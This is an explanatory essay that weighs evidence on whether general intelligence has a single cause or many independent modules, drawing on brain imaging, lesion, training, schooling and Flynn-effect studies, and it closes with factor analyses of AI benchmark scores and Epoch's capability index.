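Overlap alone doesn't show that the shared parts vary independently. In *Fractionating Human Intelligence* (2012), Hampshire, Highfield and colleagues examined whether they do. They scanned 16 people doing the twelve tasks and compared the results with the scores of more than 44,000 people who had done the tasks online. Within a set of regions that many demanding tasks activate, they looked for groups of voxels that were active in the same tasks. They found two networks, one for working memory and one for reasoning. A whole-brain analysis added a third, for verbal material.

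The test scores divided in much the same way. Remembering strings of digits, for example, had a loading of 0.71 on a verbal factor in the scores and 0.83 on the verbal network in the brain. Mentally rotating shapes had a loading of 0.66 on the reasoning factor and 0.84 on the reasoning network. Across the twelve tasks, each of the three factors had a correlation above 0.8 with its counterpart in the brain.

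Hampshire and Owen describe three possible sources of *g*. Every task might use one dominant network. Tasks might instead use several independent networks at once, which is the sampling model with very large modules. Or some diffuse property of the brain that fMRI can't detect might make all of a person's networks work better or worse.

They reject a dominant network because the regions fall into two separate groups. From task to task, activity at the front of the left insula (a fold deep in the side of the brain) rose and fell with activity at the matching spot on the right, with a correlation of 0.91. A second group, in the frontal and parietal lobes, had internal correlations between 0.59 and 0.98. Correlations between the two groups ranged from −0.24 to 0.10. But these are correlations across tasks, and two networks that are active in different tasks can still both work well in the same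 people.

To test for a diffuse property, Hampshire and Owen simulated people whose network capacities were correlated to various degrees. For each task, they weighted these capacities by how strongly the task activated each network, added noise, and then factor-analysed the resulting scores. The simulated scores best matched the real ones when the capacities were almost uncorrelated. Correlations above 0.35 produced only one significant factor, whereas the real scores had three. Hampshire and Owen concluded that *g* mostly reflects tasks using several largely independent networks, and that diffuse properties probably contribute little.

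Haier, Karama and colleagues (2014) objected in *A comment on “Fractionating Intelligence” and the peer review process* that this independence was built into the method. The same data can support many different sets of factors, and researchers choose between them by "rotating" the factors. Hampshire's team chose a rotation that forces the factors to be uncorrelated. Before the rotation, their brain data had a general factor as strong as those usually found in test scores. A second method the team used as a check also imposed independence.

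Hampshire and Owen answered that the correlations between regions needed no rotation, and that the unrotated general factor in the brain data did not match the one in the scores. The two factors correlated at 0.17, or at 0.38 when the analysis covered the whole brain, and neither value was statistically significant. But with only twelve tasks, a correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.78, so the mismatch is too uncertain to rule out a general factor in the brain.

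Haier and colleagues also complained that Hampshire's team had averaged the brain activity of 16 people and then used it to explain differences between thousands of others. They compared this to using average test scores from counties in Massachusetts to understand how individuals differ in China. The reply to this complaint is more convincing. In the sampling model, the scans were needed only to estimate which modules a test uses ($S_i$), not how good each person's modules are ($m_k$), and a small sample may be enough for that. Hampshire and Owen avoided using brain activity to measure how good someone's networks are because it can mislead in both directions. People who have had several concussions often show more activity than normal in the regions they have trouble with, while people with obsessive–compulsive disorder often show less.

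*Yes, but flaws remain* (Haier, Karama and colleagues, 2014) stands by the critics' objections, including that the samples may have covered too narrow a range of people. The weakest part of Hampshire and Owen's argument is probably the simulation. It assumes that the more active a network is during a task, the more its quality affects the score, but a very active network may be good enough in everybody that differences in its quality don't affect scores. The estimate also depends on the resting activity that researchers subtract from activity during the task. Hampshire and Owen acknowledge that a lower baseline, more closely correlated capacities or an extra general network would all have the same effect on the simulated scores. The study makes it plausible that the networks are independent, but doesn't measure whether they are.

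*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a passage in which Hanson cites the study as evidence that many distinct modules contribute to each task. But two or three networks are not many. If three equal and independent networks made up the total, raising one by a standard deviation would raise the total by 0.58 standard deviations, or about 9 IQ points. The same calculation with a thousand modules gave half a point.

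### Regions that serve many hard tasks

The neuroscientist John Duncan has long argued for something closer to a single basis. In a 2000 review, he and Owen, who later worked with Hampshire, described regions of the frontal lobe that respond to very different mental demands. These regions and parts of the parietal lobe are now known as multiple-demand regions, and Hampshire's team found its two networks in them. If every hard test depends on these regions, *g* could largely be a measure of how well they work. They would then be an obvious target for improvement, if they can be improved as a unit.

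Soreq and colleagues tested how uniform these regions are. More than half of the voxels active in any of their twelve tasks were active in at least nine. They trained a program to use one minute of scanning to identify which task someone was doing, then tested it on new people. Random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. The table gives the program's accuracy (as F1 scores, which count all twelve tasks equally) when it used activity, changes in the connections between regions, or both.

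| Part of the brain | Activity | Connections | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions active in all twelve tasks | 38% | 43% | 52% |
| Regions whose activity rises or falls in many kinds of task | 42% | 43% | 56% |
| Whole cortex (the brain's outer layer) | 49% | 69% | 74% |

So even the regions that every task used behaved differently from task to task, and finer maps show variety within those regions. Kwon (2025) compared zones of the insula with a large database of published imaging results. Some zones matched topics from every domain of psychology, while others matched topics from only one.

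Soreq and colleagues interpret their results as support for an updated version of Thomson's theory, in which each task uses a different but heavily overlapping set of connections. But a single general-purpose part would also behave differently in each task. A computer's processor performs different operations for each program, and someone who recorded its activity could learn to tell which program was running. The processor is still one part, and a faster one speeds up every program limited by processor speed. Similarly, in Duncan's theory of adaptive coding, frontal nerve cells adjust to whatever the current task requires.

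In the sampling model, a network counts as several modules if its parts vary independently between people. Someone who wants to improve the network needs to know whether one change would make it better at all its tasks. Finding that the network's activity differs between tasks doesn't show whether either is true.

Comparisons between people give more direct evidence about *g*. Among 58 of the participants, the more accurately the program could tell a person's tasks apart from their connections, the higher that person tended to score overall, with a correlation of 0.39 when the program used the whole cortex. The regions active in all twelve tasks did not predict scores strongly on their own, which counts against the idea that *g* is simply the quality of a common core.

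This evidence doesn't favour independent modules either. Soreq and colleagues describe *g* as a composite measure of the brain's capacity to leave its resting state and take up whatever configuration a task needs. If that capacity differs between people and helps on every task, it is close to being a common cause. But it would account for only about 15% of the variance in overall scores, and some of that may be an artefact, because people who concentrate and keep their heads still are likely to produce cleaner scans as well as better scores.

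Other evidence points to properties that extend beyond any one network. The *Michigan Neural Distinctiveness (MiND) study protocol* describes work by Park and colleagues, who measured how distinct older adults' patterns of brain activity were during simple visual tasks. They looked only at the visual part of the brain, yet distinctiveness there accounted for 30% of the variance in performance on much more general thinking tasks. Perhaps ageing makes activity patterns less distinct throughout the brain, and the visual cortex is just a convenient place to see it. That would be a common input for differences between old people, though it might matter less among the young.

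Studies of the brain's wiring suggest that the balance between its general and specific properties depends on a person's ability. *Individual differences in white matter microstructure of the face processing brain network* compared the fibres that serve face recognition with fibres across the whole brain. The two were more distinct in people of higher ability. Process overlap theory similarly predicts that test scores correlate less among people of higher ability. But the data included only a few short tests of face processing, so the estimates of face-processing ability are rough.

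### What brain damage does to test scores

A region can be active during a task without being needed for it. Studies of brain damage test more directly whether a region is needed, usually by lesion mapping. For each voxel, researchers compare the test scores of patients whose injury includes it with those of patients whose injury doesn't.

In *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010), Gläscher and colleagues used this method to study 241 patients with damage confined to particular parts of the brain. They estimated each patient's *g* from a battery of tests. Low *g* was associated with damage to a limited set of frontal and parietal regions and to the fibres connecting them. McFarland notes that an earlier report, apparently on the same patients, had found distinct patterns of damage for each broad ability. Once Gläscher and colleagues removed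 *g*, the effects on those abilities were no longer significant, but they may not have been zero, because removing *g* leaves less variance in which to detect them.

In *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function revealed by lesion mapping* (2012), Barbey and colleagues reported a similar result from 182 patients. Damage to a network of frontal and parietal regions, mainly on the left side, and the fibres between them was associated with both lower *g* and worse executive function. Process overlap theory fits these findings well, because in that theory more tests draw on executive processes than on any others.

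A lower *g* after damage to these places doesn't mean that every ability has declined. Suppose ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, and an injury lowers a patient's scores on three of them by two standard deviations each and leaves the other seven unchanged. The patient's total falls by 0.81 standard deviations, or about 12 IQ points. Zaidel (2016) argues in *Overall intelligence and localized brain damage* that because the Wechsler subtests together draw on widely separated parts of the brain, a patient's overall score can mislead about where intelligence is located, while individual subtests reveal more local functions.

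Protzko and Colom (2021) reviewed the effects of damage confined to particular parts of the cortex and concluded that it causes local deficits rather than lowering all abilities. They argued that this rules out models in which a loss of one ability must lower the others that correlate with it. The models that fit this evidence best were Thomson's and a common-cause model in which *g* and the narrower abilities each affect test scores separately, so that an injury can remove a narrow ability without affecting *g*.

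So selective damage doesn't settle the dispute between common causes and sampling, and neither would damage that lowered every score. An injury that destroyed a random selection of modules would lower each score in line with the test's loading, just as damage to a common cause would. The algebra is the same as for a genetic variant that affects many scattered modules. If damage is usually selective, modules that serve similar tests must tend to be close together rather than randomly placed, as in the version of the sampling model with clustered overlap.

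Damage to fibres complicates this further, because a small injury to a bundle of them can disconnect modules that are far apart and so lower many scores, even if no module was at the site of the injury.

### Why damage and improvement differ

Even if damage to one part of the brain lowered every score, improving that part might not raise them. Damage to parts of the brainstem can cause a coma, which ruins performance on every test, but we wouldn't expect a better brainstem to make an alert person much smarter.

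This asymmetry has two causes. The first is that an injury can remove everything a part contributes, while an improvement usually makes a working part only somewhat better. Suppose each of 1,000 modules contributes, on average, five times as much as its standard deviation across people. Destroying 20 modules would lower the total by 3.2 standard deviations, or 47 IQ points. Raising each of those 20 modules by one of its own standard deviations would raise the total by only 0.63 standard deviations, or about 9 points.

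The other reason is that a part can be necessary without being what limits performance. Suppose someone passes the executive part of a task 95% of the time and the rest of it 70% of the time, so they succeed on 67% of attempts. If an injury cuts their chance of passing the executive part to 5%, they succeed on about 4%. If a treatment makes that part perfect, they succeed on 70%. Improving the executive part therefore helps little, even though damaging it is disastrous. Improving it would help more if it were the person's weakest part, as in the earlier ten-step example.

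Even if there is no single spot where damage lowers every score, a single thing could still improve them all. A sedative can impair many abilities at once by acting on nerve cells throughout the brain, and a treatment that made nerve cells everywhere work slightly better could raise many scores in the same way. Lesion maps compare damage in one place with damage in another, so they would not reveal a property spread evenly through the brain.

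## Evidence from attempts to raise human ability

Damaging a part of the brain is a poor guide to what improving it would do, so attempts at improvement are better evidence. Nobody knows how to make nerve cells more efficient throughout the brain, so researchers cannot directly test several candidates for a single thing that would raise general ability if improved. Working memory is easier to test because people can practise it.

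### Training working memory

Working memory capacity and reasoning correlate at about 0.85 after correction for measurement error, according to *Training Working Memory for Two Years* (Watrin, Hülür and Wilhelm, 2022). If this is because capacity limits reasoning, raising someone's capacity by one standard deviation should raise their reasoning by about 0.85 standard deviations, or 13 IQ points. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes training studies as a promising way to test this, since a correlation alone can't show which ability affects the other.

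*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues, 2008) reported the first prominent success. Participants practised the dual n-back task, in which they follow a series of positions and a series of sounds at once and report when either one matches the one *n* steps earlier. The program adjusted the difficulty to each person. Participants trained for about 25 minutes a day on 8, 12, 17 or 19 days and took a test of abstract patterns before and after. They improved more on the test than people who had not trained, and the difference accounted for 7% of the variance in scores. Those who trained for more days gained more.

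Two features of the design make this result hard to interpret. Each person's reasoning score came from a single kind of puzzle, so the training may have taught something useful for those puzzles and little else. The comparison groups were also given nothing to do between the two tests, while people who have spent weeks on brain training may expect to do better and try harder. An active control group, which spends the same time on another task, removes much of this difference.

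Watrin and colleagues list nine meta-analyses of working memory training. Four of them report separate results for the two kinds of control group: Melby-Lervåg and colleagues (2016), Soveri and colleagues (2017), Sala and colleagues (2019) and Teixeira-Santos and colleagues (2019). The table gives the trained group's average advantage, in standard deviations, on abilities it had not practised.

| Meta-analysis | Compared with passive controls | Compared with active controls |
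|---|---|---|
| Melby-Lervåg and colleagues (nonverbal ability) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Soveri and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Sala and colleagues | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Teixeira-Santos and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.14 |

In three of the four, the advantage shrinks by half or more with active controls, and none of the values in the last column differs significantly from zero. The four cover some of the same studies, so they aren't independent confirmations. Au, Sheehan and colleagues (2014), a team that included Jaeggi, published a more favourable meta-analysis, in which they called working memory a "critical bottleneck" for reasoning. Melby-Lervåg's group later attributed such positive results partly to the choice of studies and the type of control group.

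Several experiments found that training didn't even improve working memory beyond the practised tasks. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, young adults did 20 sessions of dual n-back, while an active control group practised tracking moving objects. Both groups became much better at their own task and stayed better for at least six months, but neither improved on any other test, including other tests of working memory. Guye and von Bastian (2017) got the same result from 142 people aged 65 to 80 after 25 sessions. *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults*, which compared n-back with speed training in people aged 30 to 60, also found no benefit for working memory or reasoning.

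If practice doesn't raise working memory capacity, its failure to improve reasoning can't show that capacity is unimportant to reasoning.

#### Longer programmes

Perhaps the training was too short. Half of the studies in one review gave eight hours or less, which is very little compared with how much people use working memory in daily life. Watrin and colleagues therefore had 112 German school students, initially in ninth grade, practise three working memory tasks for an hour every two weeks over two school years, 40 hours in all. Another 113 students took only the tests at the beginning and end.

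Scores on the factor common to the three practised tasks rose by 24 percentage points in the trained group and 7 in the control group, a difference of 2.37 standard deviations. If this were a real gain in capacity, and capacity drove reasoning, the trained group's reasoning should have improved by about 2 standard deviations, or 30 IQ points, more than the control group's. It improved by only 0.08 standard deviations more, or about 1 IQ point. On tests of knowledge, the trained group did 0.10 standard deviations worse than the control group. The significance test that Watrin and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval for reasoning of roughly −0.17 to 0.33, so a gain of up to 5 IQ points remains possible.

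The students were not randomly assigned, and 43% of those recruited for training were missing from the final analysis. Watrin and colleagues argue that this dropout would, if anything, make training look more effective. A more serious problem is that the study included no working memory tests that the students hadn't practised. The researchers suspect the students learned to use the same capacity more efficiently, with strategies that helped only on tasks like the ones they practised.

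The main opposing result comes from *Hundred Days of Cognitive Training Enhance Broad Cognitive Abilities in Adulthood* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger, 2010). The researchers trained 103 adults aged 65 to 80 and the 101 young adults whose daily scores they later used to compare differences within and between people. Each person practised twelve tasks for about an hour a day on a hundred days. The researchers measured each ability with several unpractised tests and looked for gains shared across those tests, which learning a trick for one test could not produce. Both age groups showed such gains, including gains in reasoning and memory for events among the young adults. When 80 of the young adults returned two years later, Schmiedek and colleagues (2014) still found a reliable advantage.

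This is the best evidence that practice can improve broad abilities, although the control groups were passive and had only 44 younger and 39 older people. But it isn't good evidence that there is a single underlying thing to improve. Only three of the twelve tasks trained working memory, and they were the same three kinds that Watrin and colleagues used. The other nine trained speed and memory for words, numbers and objects. If this programme did work better, either the extra hours or the extra variety could explain why.

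Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer (2019), in *A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training*, compared people who said they used brain training with people who said they didn't, in two internet samples totalling 60,222 participants. They found that users had no advantage in working memory, reasoning or verbal ability. By itself, this is weak evidence that brain training doesn't work, because people worried about their memory may be more likely to take it up.

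### What a year of school adds

Schooling is an input shared by many skills, since it exercises them for thousands of hours. People who spend longer in school have higher test scores, but children with high scores also tend to stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined studies that tried to separate the effect of schooling from this tendency, with 142 estimates from 42 data sets and more than 600,000 people.

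Some of the studies compared people who had the same test scores as children but later got different amounts of schooling. Each extra year was associated with a gain of 1.2 IQ points. Other studies used changes in the law that kept some pupils in school longer. Norway, for example, added two years of compulsory schooling at different times in different places, so researchers could compare men from places that had made the change with men from places that had not. Across the studies of law changes, the average gain was 2.1 points per extra year.

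A third group of studies used birthday cutoffs for starting school. Children born just before the cutoff are almost the same age as those born just after it, but have had a year more of school. The gain from that extra year was 5.2 points, though nobody had tested whether it lasted into adulthood. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob warn against relying too heavily on this figure.

The gains extended beyond material that schools teach directly. In the cutoff studies, scores rose by 6.2 points on tests of subjects such as reading and arithmetic, and by 3.8 points on other tests. In the law-change studies, scores on tests that require little outside knowledge rose by 2.3 points. The gains in the law-change studies were no smaller at age 71 than at 18, but in the studies that controlled for childhood scores, the estimated gain fell from 2.2 points at 18 to 0.5 at 83.

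Schooling has a much better record than working memory training, but it takes far more time. If a school year contains a thousand hours of lessons and adds 2 IQ points, 40 hours of equally effective training would add 0.08 points, which is too little for a study of a few hundred people to detect. It is also unclear how far the benefits of successive years add up.

### Whether schooling raises *g*

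If schooling raised a common property, it should raise each test score in proportion to that test's loading. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, checked this using data from 1,091 people in Scotland. Most had taken an intelligence test at 11, and all took ten tests at about 70. The researchers compared three models, controlling for the score at 11 in each. In model A, schooling affected the tests only through *g*. In model B, it also affected two of the tests directly. In model C, it had no effect on *g* and affected seven tests directly.

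The published correlations allow a rough comparison. Among people with the same score at 11, one standard deviation more schooling (1.13 years) goes with a rise of about 0.16 standard deviations in the sum of the ten tests. Multiplying 0.16 by a test's correlation with the sum gives the gain we would expect on that test if schooling worked only through what the tests share. Six of the ten tests are shown here.

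| Test | Correlation with the sum | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a story | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Matching symbols to digits | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Completing visual patterns | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Sorting letters and numbers in one's head | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Repeating digits backwards | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Repeating a sequence of positions | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

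The gains don't follow the loadings. The last three tests all depend on working memory, and for these three Ritchie and colleagues could drop the direct effect of schooling without making model C fit worse. Model C fitted significantly better than either rival, even after a penalty for its extra numbers. Ritchie and colleagues concluded that schooling improves specific skills without improving general ability. They also cite their earlier finding that, in the same people, schooling was not significantly related to reaction time or to the speed of taking in a simple image.

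Schooling has broad effects. All ten gains in the rough calculation are positive, and together they add about 2 IQ points to the total per year of school. The total is the relevant measure of whether people can do more after a year of school, while the comparison of models tests whether the gains are in the right proportions to have come from a single property.

It isn't a clean test of that either, because any ten gains can be described as ten direct effects, even gains that came through a common property. If schooling raised such a property and also taught several skills directly, the gains would be out of proportion, and a model like C could fit well. Model B allowed only two direct effects. *g* also has a slightly different meaning in each model. In model C, schooling accounts for some of what the tests have in common, and *g* is what remains. The three models are almost tied on the overall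 measures of fit, with scores of 0.961, 0.963 and 0.966 on an index where 1 is perfect.

Gains in the right proportions also would not have proved that a common property exists, because improving many modules at random would produce such gains too.

Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that a general benefit could have faded in the half century between school and the later tests. On the other hand, a single test at 11 can't fully account for differences in early ability. Children who were brighter than their score suggested probably stayed in school longer, which would make schooling appear to raise *g* even if it did not. Model C fit the data best despite this bias.

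### Early gains that fade

Programmes for very young children are another broad attempt to raise ability. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob note that the effects of targeted interventions such as preschool have tended to fade by early adulthood, while the effects of extra schooling seem to last. They suggest this may be because more schooling leads to more complex work, which keeps exercising the skills that school developed.

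Mutualism predicts that gains will fade if a programme leaves the abilities' limits and couplings unchanged. In the earlier example of two abilities with a coupling of 0.3, raising one slightly above its equilibrium would raise the other by at most 11% of that amount before both fell back. A permanent change in the child's surroundings could raise the limits, and then the gains would last.

But there are simpler explanations. A preschool might teach things that other children learn a year or two later, so that the advantage disappears when the others catch up. Bailey and colleagues (2017), whom Ritchie and Tucker-Drob quote, describe some skills as "malleable but peripheral", meaning easy to improve but not very important to later development. Fade-out is therefore poor evidence for mutualism in particular, but it does show that a test taken right after a programme can greatly exaggerate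 its lasting effect, whichever theory is correct.

### Rising scores across generations

The Flynn effect, the twentieth-century rise in IQ scores, was larger than any gain from a deliberate programme. It was also uneven, with far larger gains on Raven's matrices than on vocabulary. Differences in the tests' loadings on the general factor can't explain this, because vocabulary tests had the higher loadings in the study of twins who grew up apart. If a rise in one common property had added 15 points to Raven's scores, it should have added about 18 to vocabulary scores.

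A 2013 meta-analysis by te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, which Ritchie and colleagues cite, found that the gains tended to be larger on tests with lower g loadings. Raven's matrices are an exception, since they have a high g loading and scores on them rose a great deal.

The pattern also rules out a version of the sampling model in which modern life improved modules at random, because random improvements would have raised scores in line with loadings too. It suggests the improvements were concentrated in modules used for abstract puzzles. Longer schooling may be one reason, as Ritchie and colleagues suggest, though some of the rise could come from greater familiarity with this kind of test.

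The Flynn effect need not have the same causes as differences in test scores within a generation. Suppose everyone born in 1930 had the same amount of schooling, and everyone born in 1980 had the same, larger amount. Schooling could then raise the average test score a great deal without contributing to *g* in either generation.

### Repairing a shortage

Some intellectual disabilities have a single, preventable cause. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, which the brain needs for early growth. A severe shortage during pregnancy can leave a child with a lasting intellectual disability, and adding iodine to salt is a cheap way to prevent it. People with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, can't properly break down one component of protein, which builds up and damages the brain unless they follow a special diet from soon after birth.

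These treatments work by correcting a shortage that impaired the whole brain. Extra iodine does not raise the intelligence of a child who already has enough. Suppose one person in five has a shortage that lowers their IQ by 10 points. Ending the shortage would raise the population average by 2 points, and further supplements would add nothing.

In this example, the iodine shortage would account for about 7% of the variance in IQ before the treatment and none afterwards. A researcher who studied only the treated population would have no reason to think that iodine mattered. The best thing to improve therefore depends on what people already have enough of, much as the best step to improve in the earlier bottleneck calculation was the weakest of the ten.

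Many parts of the brain need iodine, but those parts can otherwise vary independently, so iodine's effect isn't evidence against independent modules. It does contradict a strong reading of Hanson's claim that intelligence has no one place to improve, because iodine is such a place for a child with a severe shortage.

### How the predictions fared

The least successful prediction was that practising working memory tasks would improve reasoning. It assumes that working memory capacity is the common cause of *g*, or the main bottleneck, and that practice increases this capacity. In some experiments, practice did not improve scores even on other working memory tests, which suggests that the problem lies in the second assumption. These results are still consistent with the general theory of a common cause, which predicts that better skills won't transfer unless training affects the common property.

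A common cause explains schooling and the Flynn effect less well. Both raised scores on many tests, but not in the proportions that a change in a single property would produce. Defenders of a common cause can say that neither raised *g*. If so, people can get better at many mental tasks without any change in *g*, which makes it a less important target than it seems.

The sampling model predicts most of the pattern without extra assumptions. Narrow practice improves the practised tasks and others that use the same modules, while schooling exercises many modules and so raises many scores. However, the model predicts little about which scores should rise, because nobody can list the modules that a test uses. The students in Watrin and colleagues' study improved greatly on three tasks that correlate strongly with reasoning. In a simple version of the model, that correlation comes from shared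 modules. If the training had improved those modules, reasoning should have improved too, but it did not. Explaining this result with the sampling model requires the further assumption that practice changed something specific to the trained tasks.

Mutualism's prediction about training depends on whether the training raises an ability's limit. In the earlier simulation with sixteen abilities, raising one ability's limit improved each of the others by about a sixth as much. At that ratio, a real gain of 2.37 standard deviations in working memory would have raised reasoning by 0.40, slightly above the range consistent with Watrin and colleagues' results. Mutualism would fit the data if the couplings between abilities were weaker, or if the training did not improve working memory itself.

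The results don't rule out a bottleneck that affects only some people. If training helped one person in ten by half a standard deviation and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be 0.05 standard deviations, which is what Melby-Lervåg's group found with active controls. To test this, researchers would need to identify in advance the people whose executive processes hold them back, then see whether they gain more from training than similar people in a control group gain without it. The control group is needed because people with unusually low scores tend to score higher when retested, even without training.

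### What failed training cannot show

The efficiency of nerve cells could be a common cause of mental abilities even if no known exercise improves it. Similarly, height gives people an advantage at basketball, but an experiment that trained adults to shoot baskets would find no change in their height. It would be wrong to conclude from this that height doesn't affect how well people play.

The failures are therefore evidence about the methods tried as well as about minds. They make it unlikely that a few dozen hours of practice on working memory tasks would produce a large general gain in healthy people. They are much weaker evidence about drugs, genetic changes or methods not yet invented, because none of these experiments altered the brain directly. Most of the participants were also healthy people in rich countries, who are less likely than others to have a deficiency that a single treatment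 could correct.

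## Evidence from the benchmark scores of AI models

Researchers can apply factor analysis to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. A single factor often accounts for more of the variance in benchmark scores than *g* does in people's test scores. But AI models differ from each other far more than people do. In one early study, the largest model had over a thousand times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the smallest. A difference that large could make scores rise together on tasks that have little else in common.

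### The first factor analyses

Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on around thirty tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, describes their results. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and the team found three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51, so the three were not independent. Comprehension also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count. The three-factor model fitted badly, with a score of 0.70 on a fit index where researchers usually want at least 0.9.

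Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample, from a public leaderboard of open models. Many of its 3,862 entries were near-duplicates, so they cut it to 591. Scores on the twelve benchmarks they used correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They had expected to find some of the broad abilities that psychologists find in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no statistical model with those as separate factors fitted the data acceptably. The statistical model that did fit acceptably had a general factor and one narrower factor, for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

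Ilić and Gignac doubted that their general factor was intelligence. They argued, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), that the benchmarks gave good evidence of crystallised ability, or knowledge, but little evidence of fluid reasoning, so they preferred to speak of achievement. A model that has read a huge number of exam questions may score well because of that preparation rather than an ability to reason.

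This is a good reason to be careful with the word "intelligence", but it doesn't explain the correlations. Spearman's school marks also reflected achievement, and either a common cause or shared modules could explain why they correlated.

In a third early study, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that the first principal component of scores on seven benchmarks accounted for about 80% of the variance among 77 models, and the first three for 97%. They used those three components and the scores of weaker models to predict how stronger models would do on harder tasks. According to Kearns, this worked better than predicting from training compute or number of parameters. As with *g*, this predictive power doesn't favour a common cause.

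### How much one factor accounts for

More recent studies cover newer models and a wider range of tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed ten widely used benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested creativity in six domains, including storytelling. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covered cybersecurity tasks. Krakauer used five well-known benchmarks: MMLU (knowledge of many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

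| Study | Models | Benchmarks, tasks or domains | Method | Variance due to the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | Factor analysis | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | Principal components | 95% |

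*One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first component explained 79% of the variance in scores among leading models. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research institute Epoch AI found that it explained only about half. Epoch used a collection of 39 benchmarks, limited to those created since 2023 and to models with at least eight scores. Most models had no scores on most of the benchmarks, so Epoch estimated the missing ones from similar cases.

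It would be a mistake to rank these studies by how general they show AI to be, because the percentages depend heavily on how long the tests are. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed individual problems where the other studies used total scores. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the first component accounted for only 16.5% of the variance, which implies that any two problems correlate at about 0.16 on average. Now suppose we build two benchmarks of 100 problems each, and every pair of problems correlates at 0.16. The two total scores would correlate at

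$$\frac{100 \times 0.16}{1 + 99 \times 0.16} = 0.95,$$

because the peculiarities of single problems average out. A first component of 16.5% and one of 95% could therefore come from the same models doing the same kind of problem. This is probably one reason why AI benchmarks, which often have hundreds of questions, produce a stronger general factor than the short tests in an IQ battery.

The choice of tasks also matters. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a different method of evaluating AI, argues that the benchmarks in such studies are too few and too similar to represent mental tasks in general, and that Epoch's were mostly about reasoning and mathematics. But similarity can't fully explain the correlations. Epoch AI also sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other tasks, and compared how they ranked the models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks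 in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If the categories measured unrelated abilities, the correlation between them would be close to zero. Both figures are imprecise because some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common.

### A single scale for AI models

These correlations are Epoch's reason for summarising models with one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how it combines nearly 40 benchmarks. The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D_b$, and the expected score follows an S-shaped curve, which in its standard form is

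$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. $a_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known scores together, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

The index correlates with the underlying benchmarks at a median of 0.90, but at only 0.46 with one of them. Epoch points out that we should expect a high correlation because the index is calculated from those benchmarks. If 15 benchmarks all correlated with each other at 0.73, Epoch's overall median, their plain average would correlate with each one at 0.86.

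The size of a gain on such a scale is also hard to interpret. Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that scales like this can rank models, but that nobody knows whether equal distances on them are equal gains in ability. IQ scores also rank people without establishing that equal differences in score are equal differences in ability.

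A single scale can also hide weaknesses that all the models share. If every model were equally bad at reading diagrams, factor analysis would miss the weakness, just as it misses a part of the mind that works equally well in everyone. Models can therefore have only one to three underlying capabilities and still be "jagged", meaning strong on some tasks and surprisingly weak on others, although the *ADELE technical blog* argues that these two claims are incompatible.

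Haznitrama and colleagues found a weakness of roughly this kind. They gave ten recent models several tests adapted from neuropsychology, including Raven's matrices as pictures and as strings of symbols. People got about 81% right on the pictures and about 44% in a small trial of the symbol version, whereas the models generally did better on the symbols. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* makes a similar point about benchmarks that are trivial for humans and hard for AI, and replaces Epoch's single scale with four.

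### Narrower skills beneath the general factor

Epoch also found a second component in its data, but it was only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at working as agents, for example by operating a computer, and relatively bad at interpreting video and at very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". It seems to reflect what a company chose to work on more than any natural division between abilities.

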